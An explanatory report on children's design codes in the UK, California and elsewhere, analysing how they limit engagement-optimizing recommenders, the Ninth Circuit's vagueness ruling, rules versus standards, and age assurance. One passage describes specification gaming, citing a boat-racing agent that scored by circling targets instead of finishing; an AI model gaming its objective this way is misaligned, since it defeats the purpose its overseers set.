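# Children's Design Codes: How Laws Limit Engagement Optimization, and What They Show About Constraining AI

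## Engagement optimization and the laws that limit it for children

A children's design code is a law, or a code with statutory force, that regulates how companies build online services that children are likely to use. Design codes cover features such as default settings, the order in which videos appear, and late-night notifications, whereas older rules for children on the internet mostly dealt with the content a child might see or the consent a parent had to give. The United Kingdom issued the first design code in 2020. California, Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska have since passed their own, and the European Union, Australia and New York have pursued similar aims through other kinds of law.

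Many of these laws concern engagement optimization, the business practice of choosing content and design to raise measured use, such as minutes watched, return visits or clicks. Legislators object that the practice works on children too, and that minutes watched are a poor measure of a child's welfare. California's legislature found that about 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds use at least one social media platform and that more than a third report using social media constantly. Those findings appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in a case in which Meta, TikTok and YouTube filed detailed accounts of how their feeds work.

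### How a recommender chooses

A recommender is software that selects and orders what a user sees. Large services run it in stages. The paper *GoalRank* (2025) describes two stages at a short-video platform with over half a billion daily users. The retrieval stage narrows tens of millions of videos to 120 candidates for one user, and the ranking stage picks the six to show. Moderation systems remove or demote videos that break the platform's rules.

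Ranking rests on prediction. For each candidate the system estimates the probability that this particular user will do various things with it. Meta's filings, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised, list p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion) among the predictions, and Meta combines them into a single ranking score. In simplified form:

score = w₁ · p(like) + w₂ · p(comment) + w₃ · p(video completion)

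The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much the company values each action. The items with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, where the user watches or skips them. The system records what happened and trains on it to improve its predictions. This cycle of predicting, scoring, showing and learning is the ranking loop.

In a simplified example, a short-video app can show one of three clips next, A, B or C. The recommender scores each clip by predicted watch time in minutes.

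| Clip | Minutes this child would watch | Minutes users watch on average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

If the recommender knows the child's history and predicts well, it shows A and gets four minutes. If it knows only the averages, it shows B, expects two and a half minutes and gets two. Knowing the child therefore gains the app two minutes on this choice. The table doesn't show whether A is good for the child. A could be a violin lesson or a video like the "blackout challenge" one that California's lawyers raised in court in June 2026, and a recommender that ranks by expected minutes would treat the two alike. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the "blackout challenge" video reached a girl's feed before she lost consciousness.

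### The company as a second optimizer

Engineers keep changing the recommender and the app around it, and they use experiments to choose which changes to adopt. In an A/B test, the company splits its users at random, gives each group a different version and compares what the groups do. The *GoalRank* engineers divided their platform's traffic into eight groups of tens of millions of people, ran each test for at least 14 days, and tracked time spent in the app and watch time, among other measures. *UniFormer* (2026) reports a seven-day test on 5 percent of traffic at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, with the same two measures.

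*DRanker* (2026) describes how Disney+ engineers used historical data to pick four versions of a new homepage ranker, tested all four on users, and deployed the one that raised their key engagement metric by 0.48 percent. That version had ranked slightly less accurately than the other three on the historical data, so the live test found a gain that the historical data had not predicted.

On a large video platform, even a gain of a fraction of a percent is valuable. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), a series of ranking changes improved a seven-day measure of user retention by about 0.16 percent, which the engineers equate with roughly one million additional users a day. One change gave more weight to a "like" that comes late in a video, on the theory that a late like signals lasting interest. A company that tries many variants and keeps the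 ones that score best can find whatever keeps children up late, even if nobody intends that result.

Companies already impose limits on this search. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports a test of a change that raised the number of videos per session from 28.5 to 31.2. The test also tracked total viewing time and likes as "guardrail" metrics, which a change should not harm. Viewing time barely moved, so the change passed. Legislators would want this technique, but these guardrails protect use of the platform and are weak measures of the user's welfare.

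A law in this field therefore has to account for two optimizers, one inside the other. An optimizer searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on a target. The company searches over designs, including the weights in the scoring formula, and the recommender searches over clips within each design. If a law limits only the recommender's search, the company can compensate by changing the design. Suppose a law forbids the app to use the child's history, so the recommender shows clip B instead of clip A and the child watches for two minutes instead of four. The company can still test whether adding a countdown to the next clip, or cutting a clip to end on a cliffhanger, recovers some of the lost time.

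### Objectives, penalties and constraints

The objective is the quantity an optimizer tries to raise. Write U(x) for the engagement that an option x produces, where x may be a clip or a whole app design. Someone who wants to protect children from the pursuit of U has two basic ways of changing the problem:

- objective alone: maximize U(x)
- objective with a penalty: maximize U(x) − λH(x), where H(x) measures harm and λ is the weight on it
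- objective with a constraint: maximize U(x) subject to c(x) ≤ L, where c(x) is some measured property of the option and L is the limit

In the three-clip example, suppose that A does one unit of harm and the others do none. With λ = 1, A scores 4 − 1 = 3, B scores 2, and the app still shows A. With λ = 3, A scores 1 and the app shows B. But if the testing loop then improves A until the child would watch it for six minutes, A scores 6 − 3 = 3 and the app shows it again, although its harm is unchanged. Under a constraint that harm may not exceed zero, the app can't show A, however long the child would watch it.

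With only three clips, a high enough λ always reproduces the constraint. Any λ above 2 works in the original case, and any λ above 4 works once A holds the child for six minutes. But whoever sets λ has to know U and revise λ each time the optimizer improves, and a regulator usually knows far less about U than the company does. A regulator can set a constraint without doing either. In practice, though, courts and agencies enforce most legal constraints with fines, which weakens them. A company can then treat the constraint as a penalty by multiplying the fine by the chance of getting caught and subtracting the result from its expected revenue.

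The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the phrase "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to describe how rights bear on action. He held that rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations, because people are ends and not merely means. If minimizing violations were the goal instead, it might be right to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from killing several people. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. The distinction would matter if a video app company offered to fund counselling for a thousand teenagers with revenue from a feed that harms ten. Someone minimizing total harm might accept the offer, but a side constraint against harming the ten would rule it out.

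Few provisions in the design codes are side constraints in this strict sense. Several of the UK standards allow exceptions for a "compelling reason", which invites weighing the standard against other considerations. California's ban on personalized feeds for minors comes closer. It doesn't apply when a parent consents. Nozick's constraints also allow for consent, but from the person whose rights are at stake.

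### Specifications and how they fail

Legislators who want children to fare well must write a specification for companies to follow. A specification is a written statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough for someone to check the system's behaviour against it. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what is forbidden, such as notifications between midnight and six, from standards, which name a value, such as the best interests of the child, and leave its application to later judgment. Rules make good specifications because an engineer can write a test for them. With a standard, someone inside the company has to write the specification, and that person may well work for a team whose bonus depends on watch time.

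Any specification built on a measurement is subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. It is usually paraphrased as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Engagement is an example. People often watch more of what they value, so viewing time carries some information about value, but a system built to maximize viewing time will also find clips that people watch and regret. Engineers know about this problem. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the observation that a click on a video does not necessarily mean satisfaction with it, and adds a term to the training process to bring the recommender closer to what users actually prefer. Yet the paper offers a rise of about 7 percent in average viewing time as proof that recommendations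 had improved, an inference that Goodhart's law puts in doubt. YouTube told the California court that it optimizes for long-term user satisfaction, which is a better target if the company can measure it.

Specification gaming, a term from AI research, is when an optimizer satisfies the letter of a specification but defeats its purpose. In a case OpenAI described in 2016, an agent learning to play a boat-racing game scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race. A company can do the same with a statute. If a law barred clips longer than three minutes for children, the app in the toy case could split clip A into two two-minute halves and play them back to back. Both halves would comply, but the child would still watch the same four minutes.

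### Five things a law can limit

The existing laws differ a good deal in wording, but nearly all their limits act on one of five things.

Some laws limit the data the recommender may use. California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as user-shared media that a service selects or orders using information associated with the user or the user's device. In the toy case, a limit of this kind makes the recommender show B instead of A. The recommender's objective doesn't change, and B is still the clip that holds the average user longest.

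Other limits remove features, such as autoplay, which shrinks the set of designs the company may search. Limits on quantity restrict U directly. SB 976, for instance, requires a parental control that limits a child's access to an addictive feed to one hour a day unless the parent changes it. A cap like this is easy to check, but it applies regardless of whether the child spends the hour on violin lessons or on worse content.

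Limits on outcomes prohibit the harm itself. Vermont's code, for example, requires that a company's design not result in "compulsive use" of the service by a minor. Such limits are the closest to what legislators care about, but the hardest to turn into a test that an engineer can run before launch, because the harm shows up later and has many causes.

Lastly, a law can regulate the company's own procedures by requiring it to assess risks to children in writing before it releases a product, or to estimate its users' ages. Procedural limits could affect the testing loop most directly because they apply while the company is still deciding what to build, though whether they change any decision depends on who reads the assessment.

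One provision often combines several of these. The UK standard on profiling (using personal data automatically to predict a person's interests or behaviour) limits data by switching profiling off by default. It also addresses outcomes, because it permits profiling only with measures to protect the child from harmful effects. Nearly every limit also has a scope condition that determines when it applies, usually the user's age. None of the five replaces the objective, so a company that complies in full may still maximize engagement within those limits.

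### The UK Code and the laws that followed

The first design code began as an amendment to the bill that became the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who chaired the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, gathered cross-party support for a clause on children. It became section 123 of the Act, which required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, to write a code. Parliament had concluded that self-regulation did not work, according to the ICO's impact assessment for the code, *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020). The assessment also includes evidence that children were using services meant for older people. In one survey, 78 percent of 10- to 12-year-olds said they had social media accounts, although the recommended minimum age was 13.

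Section 123 applied the code to services "likely to be accessed by children". Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the commissioner and deputy commissioner at the time called this breadth vitally important, because laws that covered only services aimed at children had missed the services children actually used. The ICO estimated that around 290,000 businesses were in scope. Its staff held 57 roundtable meetings during the drafting and were surprised by resistance from news publishers, who feared the code would harm their advertising and free expression.

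The code took effect on 2 September 2020 and gave companies a year to conform. In the foreword to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the commissioner calls the code's 15 standards flexible and writes that "they do not ban or specifically prescribe". The code explains how existing data protection law applies to children rather than creating new law, and the regulator and the courts must take it into account when they apply that law. The UK therefore approached engagement through personal data. The ICO had no power over feeds as such, but a recommender that personalizes a feed has to process data about the child.

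California copied the UK model in 2022, and its legislature pointed companies to the UK guidance. Elvy (2024), in *Age-Appropriate Design Code Mandates*, argues that both codes rely less on parents as the main gatekeepers of children's privacy and more on duties on companies. The Californian law protects everyone under 18, while the federal children's privacy law of 1998 covers only those under 13. Maryland followed in 2024. Its law defines best interests and does not expressly require companies to estimate age. Vermont and Nebraska came next. The Family Online Safety Institute's guide *Cracking the Code(s)* notes that Nebraska replaced the general duty of care with tools that let minors switch features off.

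American codes have fared much worse in court than the British one, because the First Amendment protects speech and the companies argue that ordering a feed is speech. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted part of the injunction against California's code. High-privacy defaults, age estimation and clear notices took effect, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026). The duty to assess risks stayed blocked, along with the limits on profiling, harmful uses of children's data and dark patterns (interfaces whose design substantially impairs a user's ability to decide freely). This is discouraging for anyone who hoped the code would restrain engagement optimization.

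SB 976 has done better so far. An earlier appeal with the same name, the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), left most of it standing. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the trial judge refused to halt the law's feed provisions, then refused again to halt them during a new appeal. California was still defending the law before the Ninth Circuit in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Civil liberties groups oppose the law as well as companies. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it also infringes teenagers' own right to receive speech. California has since gone further with AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 and which bars defined addictive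 features for under-16s. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) records three lawsuits against it on 4 November.

Australia's minimum age law differs somewhat from the others. It keeps children under 16 from holding accounts on the platforms it covers, which puts them out of the optimizer's reach but doesn't change how the optimizer works.

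| Law | Adopted | Limits mainly | Latest step, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | 2020 | Data, defaults, procedures | In force since September 2020; conformity due from September 2021 |
| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | Outcomes, procedures | Child safety duties in force since July 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | 2022 | Outcomes; data used for advertising | Applies to online platforms generally since February 2024; Commission guidelines, not binding, July 2025 |
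| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | September 2022 | Data, defaults, procedures | Partly in force since 3 April 2026; profiling, dark-pattern and risk-assessment provisions blocked |
| California SB 976 | September 2024 | Data, quantity | Feed limits enforceable; appeal pending in October 2026; age-assurance duty from 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1709 | September 2026 | Features, for under-16s | Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November 2026 |
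| New York SAFE for Kids Act | June 2024 | Data, night notifications | Attorney General proposed rules in September 2025; Act takes effect 180 days after final rules |
| Maryland Kids Code | May 2024 | Outcomes, data, procedures | In force since October 2024; industry group NetChoice sued in February 2025 |
| Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | June 2025 | Outcomes, defaults | Statutory start date 1 January 2027 |
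| Nebraska Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | May 2025 | Features, user controls | Statutory start date 1 January 2026 |
| Australia's social media minimum age | November 2024 | Accounts for under-16s | In force since 10 December 2025 |

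## "Best interests of the child" as a legal standard

Under the first standard of the UK Code, companies should make the best interests of the child a primary consideration when they design a service. California used similar wording in its own code, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that this wording was probably too vague to enforce.

The phrase comes from Article 3 of the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which requires that in all actions concerning children, "the best interests of the child shall be a primary consideration". The article applies to social welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, and doesn't mention companies that run online services.

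The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 14* (2013) sets out how governments should apply the phrase. "Primary" means that a child's interests carry more weight than other considerations, though they don't always prevail. In adoption cases the treaty makes them "paramount", so they decide the matter. Anyone making a decision that affects children must also be able to show how they weighed the children's interests. The Committee wants decision-makers to work out what is best case by case, from the circumstances of the particular child or, when a legislature is deciding, of the group. If what is good for one child is bad for others, they should look for a compromise. The Committee admits that a concept this flexible is open to abuse. Parents have used it to defend their own interests in custody disputes, and governments have used it to justify racist policies.

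Parliament brought the phrase into British data protection law through section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which required the commissioner to consult children, parents and child development experts before writing the Code. Parliament let the commissioner choose the standards, which the Act defines, according to the ICO's *Standards of age appropriate design*, as those the commissioner finds "desirable having regard to the best interests of children".

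The Convention mainly binds governments, but Lievens argues in *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child*, an article for the ICO, that companies also have a responsibility to respect the rights in it. The ICO's *Best interests of the child* explains "best interests" to companies as "whatever is best for that individual child". It lists eight things to consider, in no order of priority, including protection from exploitation, health, play, and the child's growing ability to form a view. If a child is playing a game with friends at eleven at night, play is a reason to let the game continue, but health is a reason not to. Companies may still pursue profit, though the ICO thinks their commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

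Collinson and Persson (2022), in *What Does The ‘Best Interests of the Child’ Mean for Protecting Children’s Digital Rights?*, found little agreement among lawyers, academics or practitioners about what the phrase means. The scholars they reviewed had connected 24 Convention rights with children's digital lives. Collinson and Persson predicted that companies would defend some designs as good for most children and bad for a few, and that the ICO would then have to decide how to balance the benefits and harms.

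### How the ICO gives the words content

Standard 5 of the Code, on detrimental use of data, is easier to apply because it refers companies to judgments that other bodies have already made. It rules out any use of children's data that evidence has shown to harm their wellbeing, and any use that conflicts with government advice, other regulations or an industry's own code. The ICO says it isn't an expert on children's health, and it points companies to sources including the advertising industry's rules on pressuring children, the broadcasting code of the media regulator Ofcom, and consumer-protection principles for online games. Its *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children’s code* adds the standards of bodies such as the Children's Commissioner and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence.

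This works well where a code exists, but for engagement features there was little to refer to, since the government had no formal position on how reward loops, continuous scrolling or autoplay affect children. The UK's Chief Medical Officers had called for more research and recommended that technology companies meanwhile take a precautionary approach and "remove addictive capabilities". The ICO built on that advice by telling companies that features which use a child's data and make it hard for the child to leave are likely to breach the fairness principle in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. It also told them to let children pause a game without losing progress, not to suggest that children will lose out by stopping, and not to use personal data to start the next video automatically.

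The ICO works through data protection law, so in the toy case it could object if the app used the child's history to queue clip A automatically. If the app queued the same clip for everyone, standard 5 wouldn't apply, although the child might stay just as long.

The ICO offers a four-step self-assessment for cases that its guidance doesn't settle. After reducing the risks it has found, a company should weigh the remaining risks against the benefits to children. According to the ICO's *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts*, it should do this separately for each element of the service, so the benefits of a maths lesson can't justify a harmful notification. The ICO's *Quick start guidance* adds that the assessment must be based on evidence, but that the steps are optional. The company, which has an interest in the result, chooses the evidence and weighs the risks against the benefits.

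The Code's legal force is indirect, because under section 127 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, failing to follow it doesn't in itself make anyone liable. Parliament has since added a firmer duty, though its wording is hardly more precise than the Code's. The *Data protection and privacy* part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires companies to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they decide how to protect data. These matters include how children can best be protected and supported while using the service. The duty took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the official guidance *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

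### The same words in California's code

California's legislature unanimously passed its code in 2022. The law uses terms from the British code in direct prohibitions, with penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one. Five of its provisions depend on the disputed terms.

| Provision | What a company may not do | Exception |
|---|---|---|
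| (b)(1) | Use a child's personal information in a way it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being | None |
| (b)(2) | Profile a child by default | Safeguards are in place, and the profiling is either necessary for what the child is actively using or in the "best interests of children" for a compelling reason |
| (b)(3) | Collect, sell, share or keep information that the service doesn't need | A compelling reason why this is in the "best interests of children" |
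| (b)(4) | Use information for a purpose other than the original one | The same |
| (b)(7) | Use dark patterns to get children to give up unneeded information or privacy protections, or to do something the company has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to them | None |

Provision (b)(1) is the closest thing in the California code to a side constraint. It has no exception for benefits, so on its face a company can't offset harm to one child with benefits to a thousand others. The "best interests" exceptions refer to "children" in the plural and leave room for weighing some children against others.

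### Why the Ninth Circuit found the words too vague

American courts can strike down a law as too vague under the constitutional guarantee of due process if a person of ordinary intelligence can't tell what it prohibits, or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech, since people who are unsure what it prohibits tend to say less than they are entitled to.

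California argued that the plain meaning of "materially detrimental" is causing meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state or overall health and happiness. Its lawyers gave examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco or gambling. The Ninth Circuit replied that these were extreme cases, and that the statute gave no guidance on whether the harder cases of sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings were material. This seems right, and it matters especially for engagement optimization, because feeds that hold children's attention often make them lose sleep but rarely put them in touch with a predator.

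The court then considered who must suffer the harm. Because (b)(1) refers to "a child", a company could be liable for any single user's reaction, and the dark-pattern provision has the same problem. A company with millions of young users can be nearly certain that some feature upsets at least one of them, but it can't know in advance which upset a regulator will call material. The judges thought this raised the risk of subjective enforcement. Forbidding harm to even one child makes (b)(1) resemble a side constraint, but it also made the provision harder to defend. Such a constraint needs a sharply defined harm, because otherwise almost any design violates it.

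California relied on family law for the phrase "best interests of children". Judges use a similar phrase to decide custody, guardianship and delinquency cases, and the court accepted that it is clear enough there. But California's courts decide each custody case on its own facts and consider bright-line rules inappropriate. A judge decides after hearing evidence about one child, whereas the design code required a company to decide in advance, without such evidence, for every child who might use the service.

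The UN Committee applies the concept to groups as well, so not every legal system limits the phrase to individual cases. But Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, points out that the United States has never ratified the Convention, so the UN's explanations don't give the phrase a clear meaning in American law. The Committee's approach wouldn't have helped a Californian company much, because it also leaves the decision-maker to determine what a child's best interests are.

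The State's last argument was that a company breaks (b)(1) only if it knows or has reason to know of the harm, so it need only act on what it already knows. Courts sometimes accept a knowledge requirement as a cure for vagueness. The Ninth Circuit compared an earlier case about selling pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy, with reasonable cause to believe that someone would make illegal drugs from it. A seller in that position may be unsure what the buyer intends, but knows what an illegal drug is. By contrast, a company may know exactly when each child stops watching but not whether the lost sleep amounts to "material detriment". The court concluded that a knowledge requirement can't cure vagueness when the law doesn't define what must be known.

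The court therefore left the injunction against all five provisions in place. The ruling is preliminary, and the court decided only that NetChoice is likely to win on this point. Laws against engagement features need not be vague. A federal court found no vagueness in SB 976's term "addictive feed", which the law defines by the data a feed uses.

### Whether the words can come out

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that took part in the case as a friend of the court, considers the defect easy to fix. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), published on the day of the ruling, stresses that the court objected to certain terms and did not find that the provisions burdened companies' speech. The legislature could therefore delete those terms and keep the limits on data and manipulation. "Best interests" would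 be the easiest to remove because it appears only in exceptions. EPIC adds that the newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use these terms.

This is convincing for (b)(2), (b)(3) and (b)(4). Without the exception, (b)(3) would forbid companies to collect or keep data that the service doesn't need, which is a clearer and stricter rule. But deleting the exception might also remove something useful. The ICO counts preventing child sexual exploitation as a compelling reason to depart from high-privacy settings, and without an open exception, the legislature would have to name such cases in the law. The profiling limit would also remain, though a company could still argue that profiling is "necessary" for a personalized feed that the child has opened.

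EPIC's answer works less well for harm. If the legislature deletes "materially detrimental" from (b)(1), that provision no longer prohibits anything, and the dark-pattern provision covers only privacy. To keep a limit on harm, the legislature has to say which harms it means, and members who agreed on "well-being" may disagree about specifics such as bedtimes. Johnson, who filed a brief supporting the law for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, advises lawmakers to avoid terms like "best interests of children" or define them clearly. Maryland did define best interests, and NetChoice is suing over that law as well.

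### Rules, standards and a streak counter

Legal theorists have long considered whether lawmakers should settle such questions in advance. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, analysed the problem in terms of timing and cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) uses the example of toxic waste. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later whether a given substance was hazardous.

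Someone has to pay for the studies behind the list, so a rule costs more to write. A standard costs more to use, because every company and every court has to work out what it means. In simplified form, let F be the cost of writing a law, a the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times someone has to apply it. A rule is cheaper overall when:

n × (a_standard − a_rule) > F_rule − F_standard

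Kaplow concludes that rules work better for similar conduct that occurs often, and standards work better when conduct varies so much that any particular situation is rare. He also argues that people obey rules better than standards because it is easier to find out what a rule requires.

Suppose, as a test, that a homework app counts the consecutive days on which a child has done at least one exercise, and resets to zero if the child misses a day. One twelve-year-old who used to avoid maths now does ten minutes after school to keep the streak going. Another has a 200-day streak. She often remembers it in bed and gets up shortly before midnight to save it, so she is tired at school.

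A flat rule could ban streak counters for users under 18. An engineer could check compliance in a minute. The rule would protect the second child but take away something that was helping the first. The company could also easily get around it by replacing the number with a cartoon plant that wilts when the child misses a day, and the second child would get up to water it. Kaplow notes that specific provisions make evasion easier in tax law too.

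A better rule would allow the counter but require that a child can make up a missed day later without losing the streak. The first child would keep her incentive, and the second could stay in bed. But a legislator can write this rule only after learning that the deadline causes the harm. Suppose the research to find that out costs $2 million, and each company would spend $30,000 working out what an open standard means for its counter, or $5,000 checking a rule. If the standard itself costs nothing to write, the rule pays for itself once 80 companies use such counters. The ICO's estimate that 290,000 businesses fall within its Code suggests that more than 80 companies will often share a common feature, so Kaplow's reasoning favours rules for common features.

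Under standard 1 of the UK Code alone, the company could not decide what to do with the counter, because keeping it is best for the first child and removing it is best for the second. The company could switch the counter off only for children who use the app late at night, but it would have to profile them, and the Code requires profiling to be off by default unless there is a compelling reason. The ICO's guidance on standard 5 is much more helpful. The counter runs on each child's usage record, so the Code covers it. The guidance advises companies to let children take breaks without losing progress, and not to suggest that they will lose out by stopping, which comes close to the better rule. Kaplow would call this standard "rule-like", because his distinction depends on how much companies can find out in advance about what the law requires, whatever its wording.

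Under California's (b)(1), the benefit to the first child wouldn't count. The outcome would depend on whether the second child's tiredness was "material", a question the Ninth Circuit said nobody could answer. If the app has two million young users in California and one in a hundred gets up at night to save a streak, the maximum penalty for a negligent violation is $2,500 for each of 20,000 children, or $50 million. A cautious company would remove the counter for everyone rather than risk that penalty, though a bolder one would keep it and hope that a court considers tiredness trivial.

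### What a standard needs in order to work

Other areas of American law use open-ended standards. Negligence law requires "reasonable care" without listing what that involves, and in the same month as the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The "best interests" standard itself works in family courts. But California's code largely lacked three things that help such a standard work.

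Companies in Britain can consult the ICO about what the standard requires before they act, although the ICO borrows much of its expertise and leaves the first assessment to the company. California's code provided for penalties only through a civil suit by the Attorney General, so a company might first learn the official view of a feature such as a streak counter from a legal complaint. The legislature had pointed companies to the UK guidance, but that guidance relies on British medical officers and British industry codes. The Ninth Circuit stressed the lack of guidance in the statute itself, so an agency's advice might not have saved the challenged provisions.

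Precedents also help. Kaplow describes a precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, because once a court has decided that a midnight deadline is detrimental, other companies know. Family judges can draw on a long record of precedents, but the first company sued under a design code has none. Kaplow is sceptical about waiting for precedents, since everyone lacks guidance until the first decision and one case provides only one data point. It may be cheaper to commission a study at the start and publish the answer. This seems clearly right for streak counters, since app companies already have the usage data the study would need.

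The last is a chance to correct a mistake before punishment. In Britain the ICO can issue a warning or a reprimand before it considers a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of global turnover, whichever is higher. California's legislature added a similar protection in August 2022, giving companies 45 days to fix a violation after written notice from the Attorney General, and then lengthened the period to 90 days. The courts blocked that provision too, because its text was tied to the risk-assessment duty that the Ninth Circuit had found likely unconstitutional in 2024. NetChoice argued that without the cure period the code becomes a "punitive, strict liability regime". The Ninth Circuit wasn't persuaded on the record it had, since the State would apparently still have to prove negligence or intent.

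The court's reasoning on vagueness didn't depend on the missing cure period. Restoring it would have given companies fair warning, since they would learn from a notice what the Attorney General considers detrimental, but it wouldn't have stopped an Attorney General from sending notices only to companies that are out of favour. A cure period also delays protection for children. The company had to state in writing that it had taken measures against a repeat, but that wouldn't help the child who got up every night in the meantime. And a company that tests designs for two weeks at a time, as the *GoalRank* engineers did, could complete six tests within the 90 days.

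## Finding out which users are children

A limit on engagement optimization, however well worded, protects only the users a company applies it to. A video app that is barred from using children's viewing histories has to decide whether each user is a child. Often the company has little evidence except a birth date the user typed in, so how well the limit protects children depends largely on what the law requires when the company is unsure.

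### Four legal triggers

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers services directed at children under 13, such as a cartoon game. It covers a general-audience service, such as a video app, only if the company has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13.

The British and Californian design codes cover any service "likely to be accessed by children" under 18. California's code lists six indicators of this, including advertisements marketed to children, design elements such as cartoons, and company research showing that children make up a significant part of the audience. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit read the list to mean that any one indicator is enough. The code could therefore cover a ride-hailing app if enough children use it, even if nothing on it is meant for them.

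Until 1 January 2027, California's law on addictive feeds, SB 976, requires a company to withhold such feeds only from users it knows to be minors. From that date, the company must withhold them from every user unless a parent has consented or the company knows or has reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

| Trigger | Example | If the company doesn't know a user's age |
|---|---|---|
| Service directed at children | COPPA | On a children's service, the law applies anyway; a general service mostly escapes it |
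| Actual knowledge that the user is a minor | SB 976 until the end of 2026 | The user gets no protection |
| Service likely to be accessed by children | UK Code, California's design code | The company must estimate ages or protect everyone |
| User not reasonably determined to be an adult | SB 976 from January 2027 | The user gets the protection |

### What a company gains by not knowing

Many platforms responded to COPPA, an early law with a knowledge trigger, by barring under-13s in their terms and asking users to state their own age, according to *Children Are Not the Enemy* (Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues, 2026). If a child lied, the child had circumvented the rules and the platform had still done what was expected of it. The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* for the state's proposed SB 976 rules cites studies showing that millions of under-13s use services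 whose terms exclude them.

The toy case from the first section shows the incentive not to check ages. The child watches for four minutes if the app can use her history and for two if it can't. Suppose the app has 200,000 users like her, and 20,000 of them gave their real birth dates. Under an actual-knowledge trigger, the app loses two minutes for each of those 20,000, or 40,000 minutes every time it picks a clip. If the company bought an age check that identified 180,000 of the minors, it would lose 360,000 minutes and pay for the check as well. An A/B test of the check would show watch time falling, and the company might well drop it without anyone deciding to harm children.

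From January 2027, under SB 976, an app loses viewing time if it doesn't know which of its users are adults. If the app also has 800,000 adult users, and each would watch two minutes longer with a personalized feed, it loses 1.6 million minutes per clip by not knowing who they are. This gives it a good reason to check ages, but also a reason to pick a lenient check, because each minor who passes as an adult adds another two minutes of viewing.

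The proposed rules try to prevent lenient age checks. A company could not rely on a user's own statement of age, on its terms of service, or on payment methods that minors can use. If a check was inconclusive, the company could not treat the user as an adult. Its decision would also have to be reasonable given everything it knows about the user, including the data it uses for marketing. For example, a company that sells advertisers access to 15-year-old football fans could not treat those users as adults when choosing which clips to show them. The company would also have to publish figures on how well its method identifies minors, but the draft requires only that the method be "reasonably effective" and doesn't specify how many minors it may miss.

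Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, another Californian law, phones and app stores will send apps a signal with the user's age range. The draft treats that signal as actual knowledge, so a company can't ignore a signal that a user is under 18. It can also rely on a signal that the user is an adult, unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. But the signal is based on an age that someone typed in when setting up the device. This works if a parent sets up the phone, but it leaves a gap if the child does, because the signal then depends on the child's own declaration of age.

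Outsiders will also struggle to tell how many children a company has missed. SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors use their services, but the trial court blocked that requirement and California didn't appeal, as the Ninth Circuit noted in its 2025 opinion.

### How age checks work, and how often they fail

Age assurance covers every method of finding out or estimating a user's age. Besides self-declaration, the Australian Government distinguishes three methods. Verification matches a user to documents. Estimation works from physical features such as a face or hand movements. Inference draws on existing information about the user; for instance, an account opened fifteen years ago probably belongs to an adult.

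Facial age estimation has the most published test results. The user takes a selfie, a model trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age, and the software compares the estimate with a threshold. The provider should then delete the picture. The process typically takes 40 seconds or less.

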